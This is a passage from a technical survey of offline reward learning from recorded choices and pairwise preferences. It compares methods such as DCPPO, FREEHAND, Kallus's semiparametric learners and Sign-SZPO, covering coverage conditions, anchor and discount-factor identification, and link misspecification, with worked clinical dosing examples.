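2. adds the estimated reward and subtracts the penalty
3. raises any negative result to 0 and cuts any result that exceeds the number of visits left
4. picks the dose with the highest result.

DCPPO uses the discount factor to model how the doctor chose. When planning, it maximizes the undiscounted total reward, which gives all visits equal weight, so it can recommend a policy that puts more weight on later visits than hers does.

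The penalty has to exceed the combined error in the estimated reward and the estimated future value. Then, with high probability, no penalised value is higher than the true value, and the learned policy falls short of the optimal one by at most twice the total penalty that the optimal policy would incur along its own path. Li and colleagues take this bound from a 2021 analysis of ordinary offline learning by Jin and colleagues, and add a result showing how large the penalty must be when the rewards are estimated.

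### What the guarantee requires

The data have to cover the optimal policy. In matrix form, the condition is

Λ ≥ c† · n · E[φφᵀ],

where the expectation is over the conditions and doses of patients under the optimal policy and c† is a positive constant. The inequality means that in every direction, the recorded features vary at least c† times as much as they would among n optimally treated patients. With one feature for each combination of condition and dose, the record has to contain each of the optimal policy's combinations at least c† times as often as that policy would produce it. The constant 1/c† then plays the role of the step coverage coefficient C_st.

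Theorem 4.3 of Li and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

suboptimality ≤ c · (1 + γ) · |A| · d^(3/2) · H² · e^H · √(ξ/n),

where |A| is the number of doses, ξ is a logarithmic term and c absorbs the coverage constant. If coverage becomes four times worse, the bound doubles.

In the proof, the factor |A| appears because errors in the doses' values add up. The factor d^(3/2) is the product of d, from the penalty's strength, and √d, from the number of directions in which the optimal policy's features can vary. If they vary in only r directions, this factor becomes d√r. One factor of H comes from the range of the long-run values, and the other from adding the penalties over H visits.

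The exponential factor comes from converting choice frequencies into values. If the doctor gives one of two doses 1,000 times in 2,000 visits, one extra prescription changes its estimated value by 0.002. If she has given it only once, a second prescription changes the value by 0.69. When long-run values can differ by up to H, the less attractive of two doses may appear only once in about e^H visits. The required number of records grows with the square of e^H, as it does with the square of FREEHAND's κ. For ten visits, e^H is about 22,000. For four visits, it is 55 and its square is about 3,000.

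Li and colleagues write that DCPPO almost matches ordinary pessimistic learning with observed rewards, apart from the factor |A| · e^H. That fairly describes how the bound depends on n and on coverage, but for a ten-week treatment this factor is larger than everything else in the formula. They leave open whether a better analysis could remove it. The proof also uses e^−H as the smallest possible choice probability. With many doses, the true minimum is smaller by almost a factor of |A|, so strictly, the bound from this argument should include another |A|.

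The factor also depends on the assumption that each visit's reward lies between 0 and 1. Because the noise fixes the units of reward, this assumption restricts the doctor's choices. At the last visit, she could choose the drug over a zero-value alternative at most 73 per cent of the time, which rules out the 80 per cent in the two-visit example. If rewards can reach 2.2 per visit, the exponential factor for ten visits becomes e²², or about 3.6 billion.

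The estimation is easier when the doctor gives less weight to future rewards. With γ = 0.5 and rewards between 0 and 1, no long-run value can exceed 2, so a learner that uses this limit could replace e^H with e² ≈ 7.4 however long the course is. Theorem 4.3 doesn't use this limit.

Li and colleagues extend DCPPO to rewards that are not linear in a short list of features. The extension adapts the same regressions to use a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two condition-dose pairs are. An effective dimension replaces d, and the data must again cover the optimal policy. The error bound still shrinks like 1/√n for the smoothest kernels, but more slowly or not at all for rougher ones. The factor e^H remains in every case. The paper reports no experiments with either the linear or the kernel version.

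### How much a softmax doctor covers

A softmax doctor gives every available dose with some positive probability. If future patients start in the same conditions as recorded ones, she will eventually try every sequence of doses that a policy could use, so C_st is finite for every policy. She is also memoryless, so the choice model rules out the two-visit record used to prove the lower bound for step coverage.

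Kang and colleagues take the relevant decisions to be sufficiently covered because every action has a positive probability. That is true with unlimited data, but in a real clinic the probability can be far too small for the action to be likely to appear in the records. If a dose has a probability of 1 in 22,000 at each visit, a record of 500 visits has only about a 2 per cent chance of including it.

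Small probabilities also multiply over a course of treatment. Suppose a doctor with γ = 0 treats patients for ten weeks. A harsh dose earns almost 1 point less per week than a mild one, so she gives it about 27 per cent of the time. Patients who take the harsh dose in each of the first five weeks earn 1 point in every later week, while all others earn nothing in those weeks. Taking the harsh dose for the first five weeks is slightly better over the whole course, but only about one patient in 700 does so, which makes C_st about 700. If the course lasts twenty weeks and the harsh phase ten, only about one patient in 500,000 completes the harsh phase.

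Gaps in choice data carry some information, unlike gaps in comparisons. If the doctor saw 500 patients in the same condition and never gave them a certain dose, we can use DCPPO to infer that she considers it much worse than the doses she used. This inference is sound if the dose was available to her.

### What the anchor assumption hides

DCPPO fixes the level of the long-run values by setting the value of one action, the *anchor*, to 0 in every condition. Li and colleagues say this assumption does not affect their further analysis, but it can affect which policy the learner recommends.

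Suppose we add an amount c(s) to the value of every dose in condition s. The doctor's choices stay the same, but the reward that explains them becomes

r(s, a) + c(s) − γ · E[c(s′)].

van der Laan and colleagues state that every reward of this form leads to the same choices, and that no other reward does. Summing over a course without discounting, as DCPPO does when it plans, gives

new total = old total + c(s₁) + (1 − γ) · (c(s₂) + … + c(s_H)).

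The first addition depends only on the patient's initial condition, so no policy can change it. If γ is 1, it is the only addition, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If γ is below 1, policies that lead to conditions with a high c also get a larger increase in their total.

For example, suppose the doctor chooses between a full dose and a half dose at each of two visits. At the first visit, the full dose gives a reward of 1 and leaves the patient tired, while the half dose gives 0 and leaves the patient well. At the second visit, the full dose gives 1 if the patient is tired and 3 if the patient is well, while the half dose gives 0 or 2. The best plan is to give the half dose and then the full dose, for a total reward of 3. Giving the full dose twice gives a total of 2.

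The full dose is 1 point better than the half dose at the second visit in both conditions, so the doctor gives it 73 per cent of the time in both. If the analyst uses the half dose as the anchor and sets its value to 0, a well patient appears to be no better off than a tired one. With unlimited data and no penalty, the estimated rewards then lead to these conclusions:

| Doctor's γ | Full doses at the first visit | True advantage of starting with the half dose | Inferred advantage |
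|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 31% | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 27% | 1 | 1 |

For any γ below 0.5, the learner recommends the wrong first dose, even though it reproduces the doctor's choices perfectly and uses her true discount factor.

The anchor assumption is also stronger than it looks. If rewards cannot be negative, an action with a long-run value of 0 must earn no immediate reward. If the doctor gives the future any weight, every condition that action leads to must also have a value of 0. Since she gives every dose some of the time, no dose in those conditions can ever earn a reward. Ending treatment permanently can satisfy the assumption, but a half dose followed by further useful treatment cannot.

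The linear version of DCPPO also makes two assumptions that contradict each other whenever a course has more than one visit. It gives the anchor a feature vector of zeros in every condition, and Theorem 4.3 assumes that for any function V of the next condition with values in the allowed range, the expected value of V is φ(s, a) · u for some weights u. If V equals 1 everywhere, its expected value is 1 whatever the doctor does, but the formula gives 0 for the anchor.

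A narrower assumption can reconcile them. If the anchor ends treatment, and the linear formula only has to hold for functions V that equal 0 once treatment has ended, then an expected next value of 0 is correct. The functions that DCPPO computes have this property if all features are zero after treatment ends. For an anchor such as a half dose, the zero vector is harmful because the learner then assigns that anchor no reward, no future value and no penalty for uncertainty.

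### Replies from econometrics

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls identification the defining challenge of econometric work. Identification is the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from others that fit equally well. Economists respond to the anchor problem in two main ways.

One option is to make an assumption about the anchor's immediate reward instead of its long-run value. Kang and colleagues require the analyst to know the reward of one action in every condition. That action's long-run value then follows from its reward and the value of the next visit. In the two-visit example, an analyst who knows that a half dose earns 2 for a well patient and 0 for a tired one recovers all the rewards correctly, whatever the doctor's γ. The underlying identification result, which Kang and colleagues attribute to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), also requires knowing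 the discount factor, the transitions and the choice probabilities.

The difficulty is knowing the anchor's reward. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest that an outside option may reasonably have an immediate reward of zero. They also allow a more general rule that fixes the average reward under a reference policy in each condition. This resembles FREEHAND's reference distribution, which fixes a single overall reward level, but choice data leave a separate level undetermined in each condition.

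The other reply is that many questions can be answered without knowing the reward's level. Van der Laan and colleagues show that an analyst comparing policies can use the logarithm of the doctor's choice probability, ln π(a | s), in place of the reward. It differs from the true reward only by a shift of the form above, which adds the same amount to every policy's value if the analyst discounts later visits by the doctor's own γ.

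The resulting ranking reflects the doctor's own priorities, which may differ from the clinic's. With γ = 0.4 in the two-visit example, she values two full doses at 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4 and the half dose followed by the full dose at 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. She should therefore start with the full dose by her own standard, and the choice data support that conclusion whichever anchor is used. DCPPO's stated aim is to maximize the undiscounted total, which is higher when she starts with the half dose. Her choices alone cannot establish this, because her notes don't show how much better it is to be well than tired.

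### Whether choices reveal the discount factor

The discount factor is a separate assumption, and an error in it can reverse the recommendation even when the anchor is correct. Suppose the doctor, who either gives a drug or stops treatment, gives the drug to 40 per cent of patients at the first visit and 80 per cent at the second. The drug's long-run value at the first visit is ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41. If she thinks only of the present, this is also its immediate reward. Its reward at the second visit is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so giving it twice has a total reward of 0.98. An analyst who assumes γ = 1 subtracts 1.11 from the first reward for the value of the second visit. This lowers the estimated total to −0.13, so the analyst would recommend stopping treatment at once.

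The doctor may be reluctant to prescribe the drug because it is slightly unpleasant and she ignores its later benefit, or because it is very unpleasant and she takes the benefit into account. The notes fit both explanations equally well. van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor γ as known, because estimating it from choices requires additional assumptions or information.

Observing the same choice when different things follow it could supply that information. Suppose the doctor gives the drug at the first visit to 90 per cent of patients who can return, but only to 75 per cent of otherwise similar patients who cannot. The long-run values are ln 9 = 2.20 and ln 3 = 1.10. If the drug's immediate effect is the same in both groups, the difference of 1.10 must be γ times the value of the second visit, 1.11, so γ is about 0.99. This estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups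 differ in nothing else.

### DCPPO and FREEHAND compared

| | FREEHAND | DCPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Pairs of courses with a label for the better one | One person's choices, with no labels |
| Reward | May depend on the whole course | Sum of a reward for each visit |
| Model of the person | Known link function | Softmax over long-run values, with known γ |
| Missing level of reward | Subtracts a reference distribution | Sets an anchor action to 0 |
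| Transitions | Known, or estimated in an extension | Estimated, and linear in the features or the kernel |
| Pessimism | Worst reward for each policy | Penalty for each condition and dose |
| Computation | Hard in general | Standard regressions and one backward pass |
| Coverage measure | C_r | Features of the record against those of the optimal policy |

DCPPO is much easier to run because, with linear features, it needs only logistic and ridge regressions. However, this simplicity requires stricter assumptions about the form of the rewards and transitions.

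FREEHAND also requires less of the person. The doctor can look at two completed courses and say which went better without knowing why. DCPPO assumes that she correctly predicts the consequences of each dose, weighs them by a discount factor that the analyst knows, and chooses freely among all the doses. If she follows a hospital protocol, her prescriptions may mainly reflect that protocol, even if she is an excellent judge of outcomes.

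DCPPO and FREEHAND have similar statistical guarantees. Both errors shrink like 1/√n, and when weekly rewards are between 0 and 1, DCPPO's e^H is about as large as FREEHAND's κ. However, FREEHAND's guarantee holds for any target policy, while Li and colleagues state DCPPO's only for the optimal policy.

DCPPO would be a reasonable starting point for a clinic that has years of case notes, an option to stop treatment, and an experienced doctor who is free to choose the dose. If stock shortages or hospital rules often determined the dose, comparisons between completed courses of treatment would be the safer source for inferring rewards, although someone would have to collect them.

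### Other methods for recorded choices

Kang and colleagues propose GLADIUS, a method that can use neural networks and does not need to estimate the transitions. It fits the choice probabilities and the level of the long-run values together. Whenever the doctor took the anchor action, that action's long-run value should equal its known reward plus the discounted average value of the next visit, and GLADIUS penalises departures from this equation.

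Averaging the squared error over recorded visits gives a biased measure of the departure from the equation. Suppose the next visit has a value of 0 or 2 with equal probability, the anchor has a reward of 0, and γ is 1. The anchor's correct long-run value is then 1. This differs by 1 from either possible next value, so the average squared error is 1 even though the equation holds exactly. A learner could reduce this error by giving the two possible next conditions values that are too close together. GLADIUS trains a second function to predict the average next value and uses it to subtract the part of the error that comes from chance. DCPPO avoids this bias because it fixes its estimates of the next visit's value before it fits the rewards.

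Kang and colleagues report that, in simulations, GLADIUS matches or outperforms existing methods on Rust's bus-engine problem and on a version with very many states. They also prove that its training converges to the correct values up to statistical error, under conditions that sufficiently wide networks satisfy with high probability. But the method measures accuracy on average over the doctor's own distribution of conditions and choices, and it includes no pessimism. The estimated reward can therefore still be wrong for a rare treatment that a new policy would use often. Kang and colleagues suggest passing the estimated rewards to a standard offline algorithm, such as Conservative Q-Learning, which would then have to guard against such errors. The anchor also needs to appear often enough in the notes, since only those visits determine the level.

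van der Laan and colleagues address a different need. Their estimators give confidence intervals for quantities such as the value of a policy that the clinic already has in mind, and flexible machine-learning models can estimate the choice probabilities and transitions. The intervals are valid for large samples, provided that the softmax model holds and every choice probability stays above a fixed positive minimum. A clinic could use them to check a proposed guideline before adopting it, but they do not search for the best policy.

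Kim, Zhang and colleagues drop the softmax assumption in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*. They treat the doctor as an expert and look for all rewards under which her behaviour is close to optimal. Linear inequalities define this set of rewards, so standard software can search it efficiently. Ignoring logarithmic factors, with N recorded courses and adequate coverage, her policy is suboptimal by at most about √(|S||A|/N) under any reward in the estimated set, where |S| is the number of conditions. The bound has no exponential factor because the method never converts choice frequencies into values.

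A reward of zero everywhere also belongs to the set, since it makes every policy optimal. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues can select the reward that gives the expert the largest advantage over a poor alternative, such as choosing doses at random. They still do not guarantee that the selected reward is the doctor's true one. Because the method assumes that her behaviour is nearly optimal, it has little basis for improving on it. DCPPO can recommend the drug for all returning patients when she gives it to 80 per cent, because its model treats the other 20 per cent as noise. Under the linear-programming approach, by contrast, a doctor who regularly gives both doses in the same condition must consider them about equally good. Recorded comparisons can help to separate such cases, and Kim and colleagues add them as further linear constraints on the reward.

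## When the form of the preference model is unknown or wrong

FREEHAND takes the link function as an input, and DCPPO assumes the doctor chooses by softmax. Errors in these assumptions do the most harm when treatments have uncertain outcomes, or when the learner relies on the model in place of comparisons the doctor never made.

### The same labels can support opposite decisions

Suppose a safe treatment always leads to outcome S, while a risky one leads to outcome X with probability 1/3 and outcome Y with probability 2/3. The doctor prefers X to S in 99 per cent of comparisons and S to Y in 80 per cent.

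Under the logistic link, the reward of X is 4.60 above that of S, and the reward of Y is 1.39 below it. Under a *linear link*, the probability of preferring an option is 1/2 plus its reward advantage, cut off at 0 and 1. The linear link puts X 0.49 above S and Y 0.30 below it.

| Link | Expected gain from X | Expected loss from Y | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.53 | 0.92 | Risky |
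| Linear | 0.163 | 0.200 | Safe |

The two links give different results whenever the probability of X is between about 0.23 and 0.38. More comparisons of the same pairs would not show which link is right, because both fit the percentages exactly. Comparing X with Y would hardly help either, because the doctor would prefer Y about once in 400 comparisons under the logistic link and never under the linear link.

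An outcome M between S and X would be more informative. If the doctor prefers M to S 75 per cent of the time, the logistic link predicts that she prefers X to M 97 per cent of the time, while the linear link predicts 74 per cent. A few dozen comparisons of X with M would usually show which prediction is closer to the truth.

### A preference model in place of missing comparisons

Suppose the doctor prefers A to B 70 per cent of the time and B to C 70 per cent of the time, and has never compared A with C. The Bradley-Terry model puts A 0.85 above B and B 0.85 above C, so it predicts that she would prefer A to C 84 per cent of the time. The linear link predicts 90 per cent. Zhu and colleagues' result that a connected chain of comparisons is enough relies on this kind of inference.

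If her preferences are cyclic, she might prefer C to A 70 per cent of the time. The record would look the same, and only comparisons of A with C could reveal the error. If all three pairs were compared equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards would be equal and would predict 50 per cent for every pair, which contradicts the labels.

Pessimism offers no protection here because FREEHAND's confidence set allows for uncertainty about the reward but assumes a single link. With enough labels on the two recorded pairs, every reward in the set gives A about an 84 per cent chance of being preferred to C.

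### How people's judgements depart from the models

People sometimes have cyclic preferences. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky offered people pairs of gambles from a set of five, in which the prize fell from $5 to $4 as the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Several participants tended to choose the larger prize when two gambles had similar odds, but the better odds when they compared the gambles with the lowest and highest odds. Tversky selected the eight participants from a group of 18 because a preliminary test suggested they had this tendency, so the experiment doesn't show how common cycles are.

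People also disagree with one another. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that its labellers agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. At least two different situations would produce this figure. Everyone might share the same reward but pick the better answer 84 per cent of the time, or 84 per cent of people might always prefer one answer and 16 per cent always prefer the other. Asking each person the same question twice would distinguish the two cases, because individuals would change their answers only in the first.

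Pooling labels can hide how strongly people feel. Suppose 60 per cent of patients value treatment A 2 units more than B, and 40 per cent value B 5 units more than A. If each patient follows the Bradley-Terry model, 53 per cent of the pooled labels favour A, even though the average reward is 0.8 units higher for B.

A third departure is that people may compare trajectories by *regret*, meaning how far the decisions fell short of the best possible ones, rather than by total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*. They taught people a simulated delivery task and asked them to compare short segments of driving. Regret predicted the answers better than total reward did, and the rewards learned under the regret model led to better policies.

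For example, suppose a severely ill patient gets the best possible care and ends with a total reward of 2, while a mildly ill patient gets poor care and ends with 5 out of a possible 8. Under a logistic link, a doctor prefers the mildly ill patient's course 95 per cent of the time if she judges by total reward, but only 5 per cent of the time if she judges by regret. A clinic can reduce this problem by pairing patients who started in the same condition. If chance plays no part, the two rules then agree on complete courses.

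### When Bradley-Terry still ranks correctly

A common defence of the Bradley-Terry model is that a reward only has to rank the options correctly, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. If the learner picks the best of several guaranteed outcomes, any reward that ranks them correctly leads to the same choice.

With enough data, a Bradley-Terry model ranks options correctly even if the true link is far from logistic, provided that the link is increasing, each option has its own reward, and every pair is compared equally often. Under equal comparisons, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards rank the options by their total number of wins. An option with a higher true reward is more likely to beat any given opponent, so with enough data it also has more wins.

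With uneven comparisons, the fitted model can rank the options in the wrong order. Suppose the true link is linear and the data contain three kinds of comparison: B beats S 70 per cent of the time, A beats B 70 per cent, and D beats S 88 per cent. The true rewards relative to S are 0.40 for A and 0.38 for D. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model gives 1.69 for A and 1.99 for D, so it ranks D first, although the doctor would prefer A in 52 per cent of direct comparisons.

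A correct ranking is also not enough when outcomes are uncertain. In the gamble, both links ranked X above S and S above Y but led to different treatments. The defence is therefore weak for reinforcement learning with random transitions, where the learner must average rewards over possible outcomes.

### Learning a policy with an unrestricted link

In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) learns a policy without choosing a link function in advance. He considers a single decision for each case, such as one treatment y for a patient in condition x. He still assumes that there is a true reward r(x, y) and that the probability of a preference increases with the difference in reward.

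The learned policy has to stay close to a *reference policy* π_ref, such as the clinic's present practice. One measure of the distance is the *KL divergence*, the average of ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the new policy's choices. The target policy π* has the highest expected reward among all policies whose average divergence is within a fixed budget. Unless the budget is too loose to matter, the target has the form

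π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where the budget determines the positive number β. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · h(x, y) + λ(x),  h(x, y) = ln(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)).

The term λ(x) is the same for both treatments in a comparison, so it cancels. The unknown link can absorb β. What remains is

P(y₁ preferred to y₀) = Ψ(h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₀)),

where Ψ is an unknown increasing curve. Econometricians call this a *single-index model*, because everything about the pair affects the label through one number, the *index*. Every candidate policy implies its own index. If the reference gives two treatments equally often and a candidate gives them 80 and 20 per cent of the time, the index between them is ln 4 = 1.39. The learner looks for the candidate whose index best explains the labels when Ψ can be any increasing curve.

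### What the labels identify

When the link is unknown, labels cannot determine the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward and stretching the link to match leaves every probability unchanged. The unknown scale is harmless here because the divergence budget determines how far the policy moves from the reference. Adding the same amount to every treatment's reward in one condition is also harmless.

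A harder problem is that an unrestricted curve can also compensate for a nonlinear change in the scale. The logistic and linear rewards for X, S and Y differ by such a change, and the target policy depends on it. Kallus resolves the ambiguity by requiring that differences add up, so the index from Y to S plus the index from S to X must equal the index from Y to X. Most nonlinear changes violate this rule. He proves that if the possible comparisons contain enough triples of treatments, with index differences of every size in the relevant range, only changes of scale remain possible.

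Data collection must be able to produce comparisons of all three pairs in each of these triples. If the link is known, comparisons of A with B and B with C are enough to place A relative to C. If the link is unknown, the learner also needs direct comparisons of A with C, at least for enough triples to work out the link's shape.

The guarantee has a separate coverage requirement. For every condition and every pair of treatments, the probability that two independent draws from the reference policy would produce the pair must be at most a fixed multiple of the pair's probability in the record. The two probabilities are equal if both recorded treatments come from the reference policy. The target policy can't use a treatment that the reference policy never uses, because the divergence would then be infinite.

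This condition concerns everything the reference policy might do, while FREEHAND's concerns one target policy. This lets Kallus bound the average difference between the learned and target policies' choice probabilities by a constant times the error in h that remains after the best rescaling and shift. The theorem assumes that the reference policy gives every treatment it uses some minimum probability. It doesn't state how the constant grows as that minimum shrinks, which matters for language models because any one long answer has a tiny probability.

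### Three ways to fit the policy

Kallus proposes three learners:

- *PSPO* sorts the comparisons by each candidate's index and finds the increasing curve that makes the labels most probable. It then picks the candidate with the highest likelihood.
- *OSPO* estimates the curve for each candidate by averaging the labels of comparisons with a similar index. Small errors in the curve have only a second-order effect on the policy.
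- *RSPO* compares comparisons with one another. It looks for a policy whose index is higher where the doctor preferred the second treatment than where she preferred the first.

RSPO's ranking depends on whether winners are predicted correctly and on whether larger index differences go with more lopsided preferences. The second criterion gives some information about how the rewards are spaced.

PSPO converges to the target policy, but its theorem gives no rate. For simple policy classes, the errors of OSPO and RSPO shrink roughly like 1/√n with n comparisons, so halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons. The errors shrink more slowly for richer classes. In one case from Kallus, OSPO's error shrinks like n^(−1/4) and RSPO's like n^(−1/12), so halving the error takes about 16 times as many comparisons for OSPO and 4,096 times as many for RSPO.

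All three learners assume that the same curve applies to every comparison. This assumption fails if the doctor is consistent about mild cases and erratic about severe ones. If we know only that the better treatment wins more than half the time, we can learn only which treatment is better from the labels. Kallus notes that this can still be enough to identify a linear index up to scale, but generally not a much more flexible index. His theorems also assume that the policy class contains the target. If it doesn't, the three learners may approach different policies, and a close fit to the labels no longer guarantees a good policy.

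### Experiments with a distorted link

Kallus tested the learners on simulated labels with the link

Φ(u) = ½σ(4(u − s)) + ½σ(4(u + s)),

where σ is the logistic curve. It describes a population in which half the judges lean towards whichever option comes first and half towards whichever comes second. At s = 0 the link is logistic, and a difference u of 0.5 wins 88 per cent of comparisons. At s = 1.5 the same difference wins only 51 per cent, while a difference of 2 still wins 94 per cent.

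The main simulation had ten possible actions, 1,000 comparisons per run and 1,000 runs. Its baseline was *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which fits a policy directly to comparisons under a logistic link. All the methods did well at s = 0, but DPO's average reward fell as s grew. RSPO's fell too, because its practical version replaces the exact ranking objective with a logistic approximation. PSPO was less accurate but nearly unaffected by s, and OSPO did best throughout.

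A second experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and 5,000 prompts, each with two of the model's own answers. A reward model scored the answers, and the distorted link turned the scores into labels. DPO again got worse as the link moved away from the logistic curve, and the new methods deteriorated less. But OSPO and PSPO were unstable, and RSPO was the most reliable of the three. There were only four runs, and Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively. Neither experiment used human labels, so they test robustness to one family of links, not whether people judge through any single link.

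### Asking only which policy is better

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, also avoid specifying the link, and their method works for problems with many steps and random transitions. It never estimates a reward. Each update has four steps:

1. Change the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction.
2. Run the old and new policies to produce fresh trajectories.
3. Ask judges which policy's trajectories are better, and take a majority vote.
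4. Move the parameters in the chosen direction if the new policy won, and in the opposite direction if it lost.

The method needs only the sign of the difference between the policies. It assumes that the link function is smooth and increasing, and that swapping two trajectories swaps their probabilities of being preferred.

Sign-SZPO can't learn from a fixed record, because every update requires new behaviour and new judgements. It avoids the coverage problem by collecting comparisons of exactly the policies it evaluates. In the main experiments, each run had 1,000 updates with 101 simulated judges per update, or about 101,000 judgements. A clinic with only old records would have no trajectories from most of the policies the algorithm would need to compare.

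Even fresh comparisons can favour the worse policy. Zhang and Ying give an example in which one policy always earns 1. The other earns 2 with probability ε, and otherwise has a 20 per cent chance of earning 5 and an 80 per cent chance of earning nothing. At ε = 0.1, the second policy's expected reward is 1.1, but a judge who always prefers the higher reward chooses it only 28 per cent of the time, because it usually earns nothing. The majority vote favours the second policy only when ε exceeds 0.375, or about 0.277 if the judge follows the logistic link.

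Showing the judges batches of trajectories reduces this problem, provided they can compare the batches' average rewards. With batches of D trajectories, the smallest difference in expected reward that the votes can reliably detect shrinks at least as fast as H/√D, up to logarithmic factors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) uses batches for the same reason, in a method that also collects new data. However, a doctor may find it much harder to judge the average result of 50 courses of treatment than to compare two courses.

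Zhang and Ying prove that their method approaches a policy that small changes do not improve, though it may not be the best policy. They tested the method on two simulated robots, with labels generated from either a logistic or a linear link. Both their earlier method, ZPG, and an online version of DPO assumed a logistic link, even when the labels came from a linear one.

| Average return over 50 runs | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
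|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |

With the wrong link, ZPG lost 388 points on one robot and 248 on the other, while Sign-SZPO lost about 50 on each. ZPG still learned useful behaviour, which Zhang and Ying attribute to its updates having the right direction even when their size was wrong. Online DPO lost little on Hopper with the wrong link.

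### Preferences without a reward

Because no reward function can reproduce a cycle of preferences, some methods use the preference probabilities directly. In the *general preference* setting, P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a person prefers y to y′, and the only restriction is that P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) sum to 1.

The learner then needs another definition of the best policy. Imagine a game in which two players each choose a policy. Each policy produces an outcome, and the player whose outcome the doctor prefers wins. The *minimax winner* is the policy that maximises

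min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

its probability of winning against its strongest rival. Because the game is symmetric, some policy, possibly randomised, wins at least half the time against every rival. If both players choose such a policy, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a *Nash equilibrium*.

For example, suppose treatment A beats B 70 per cent of the time, B beats C 70 per cent, and C beats A 90 per cent. Each treatment loses to one of the others more often than not. A policy that gives A to a quarter of patients, B to half and C to a quarter wins exactly 50 per cent of comparisons against each treatment.

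This definition needs no link because it changes the goal. In the earlier gamble, the risky treatment beats the safe one with probability 0.99/3 + 0.20 × 2/3 = 0.46, so the safe treatment is the minimax winner. The linear link led to the same choice because it treats a probability of winning as a reward. If the logistic rewards are the true ones, the safe treatment has a lower expected reward than the risky one. Zhang and Ying criticise game-based methods because the policy that people prefer most often may not have the highest expected reward.

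### Why the record has to cover a policy's rivals

FREEHAND can learn a policy that does nearly as well as a target policy if the offline data covers the target. Covering a single policy isn't enough to find a minimax winner, because the learner has to estimate how a policy does against all other policies.

Suppose half the recorded treatments are A and half are B, the doctor is indifferent between them, and treatment C never appears. Three worlds are consistent with this record:

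| | C beats A | C beats B | Recorded treatments that no rival beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 90% | 50% | B |
| World 2 | 50% | 90% | A |
| World 3 | 10% | 10% | A and B |

In every world, a recorded treatment is a minimax winner, and its coverage ratio is only 2. But a good policy can only rarely use A in world 1, B in world 2 or C in world 3. Any policy gives at least one of these three treatments to at least a third of patients. In the world where that treatment should be rare, some rival beats the policy at least 63 per cent of the time, however many comparisons of A and B the record contains.

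A reward function would rule out worlds 1 and 2. If the doctor is indifferent between A and B, the two have equal rewards, so C must do equally well against both. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves a general version of the negative result. It constructs two problems in which the coverage ratio of a minimax winner is at most 2, and shows that single-policy coverage still isn't enough for a guarantee, even when the learner knows a small set of preference models that contains the true one.

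Research on games with several learners suggests a stronger condition called *unilateral coverage*. It requires data on the equilibrium policies and on every case in which one player switches policies while the others keep theirs. In the example, the record would have to include comparisons of C with the treatments the minimax winner uses. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) describes this condition as necessary and sufficient for meaningful guarantees, citing earlier results on games.

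For preferences between single responses, unilateral coverage requires almost as much of the data as covering every policy. A rival policy could always choose the same response, and this could be any response, so the data must contain them all. *REBEL* (2024) shows that the unilateral coefficient lies between the all-policy coefficient and its square. If the rarest response makes up 1 per cent of the data, both coefficients are at least 100.

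### Evidence from games with several players

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend these coverage results to preference data from games in which each player has their own preferences between trajectories. They prove that the data must cover more than the equilibrium, and that unilateral coverage is enough for an algorithm that is too slow to run in practice. Each player's labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so the extra coverage requirement comes from the game and doesn't depend on cyclic preferences.

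They also tested a practical method with simulated labels. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, they trained on 960 trajectories from different mixtures of players:

| Two experts | One expert, one weaker player | Two weaker players | Two random players | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 25% | 35 |
| 50% | 25% | 0 | 25% | 222 |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 239 |

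The low score for purely expert data is weak evidence for unilateral coverage, because comparing equally skilled teams gives little information about what makes a team good. The middle two rows are a better test because both datasets include random play. Replacing a quarter of the trajectories with games in which one expert had a weaker partner raised the return from 35 to 222. The benefit depended on the task. The mixture made almost no difference in a simple game of spreading out over landmarks, and the share of expert data mattered more than variety in a chase that needed precise movement. The cooks share a goal, so the experiment shows the value of data in which a partner deviates, but it is weaker evidence about opponents.

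Unilateral coverage is a worst-case requirement. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) proves a guarantee that can require less coverage, because in some cases the data only have to cover the rival that looks strongest under optimistic estimates. If the record already shows that a treatment is poor, the learner doesn't need data on every policy that uses it. This helps less with a treatment like C, which the doctor has never compared with anything, so the record can't rule out that it is strong.

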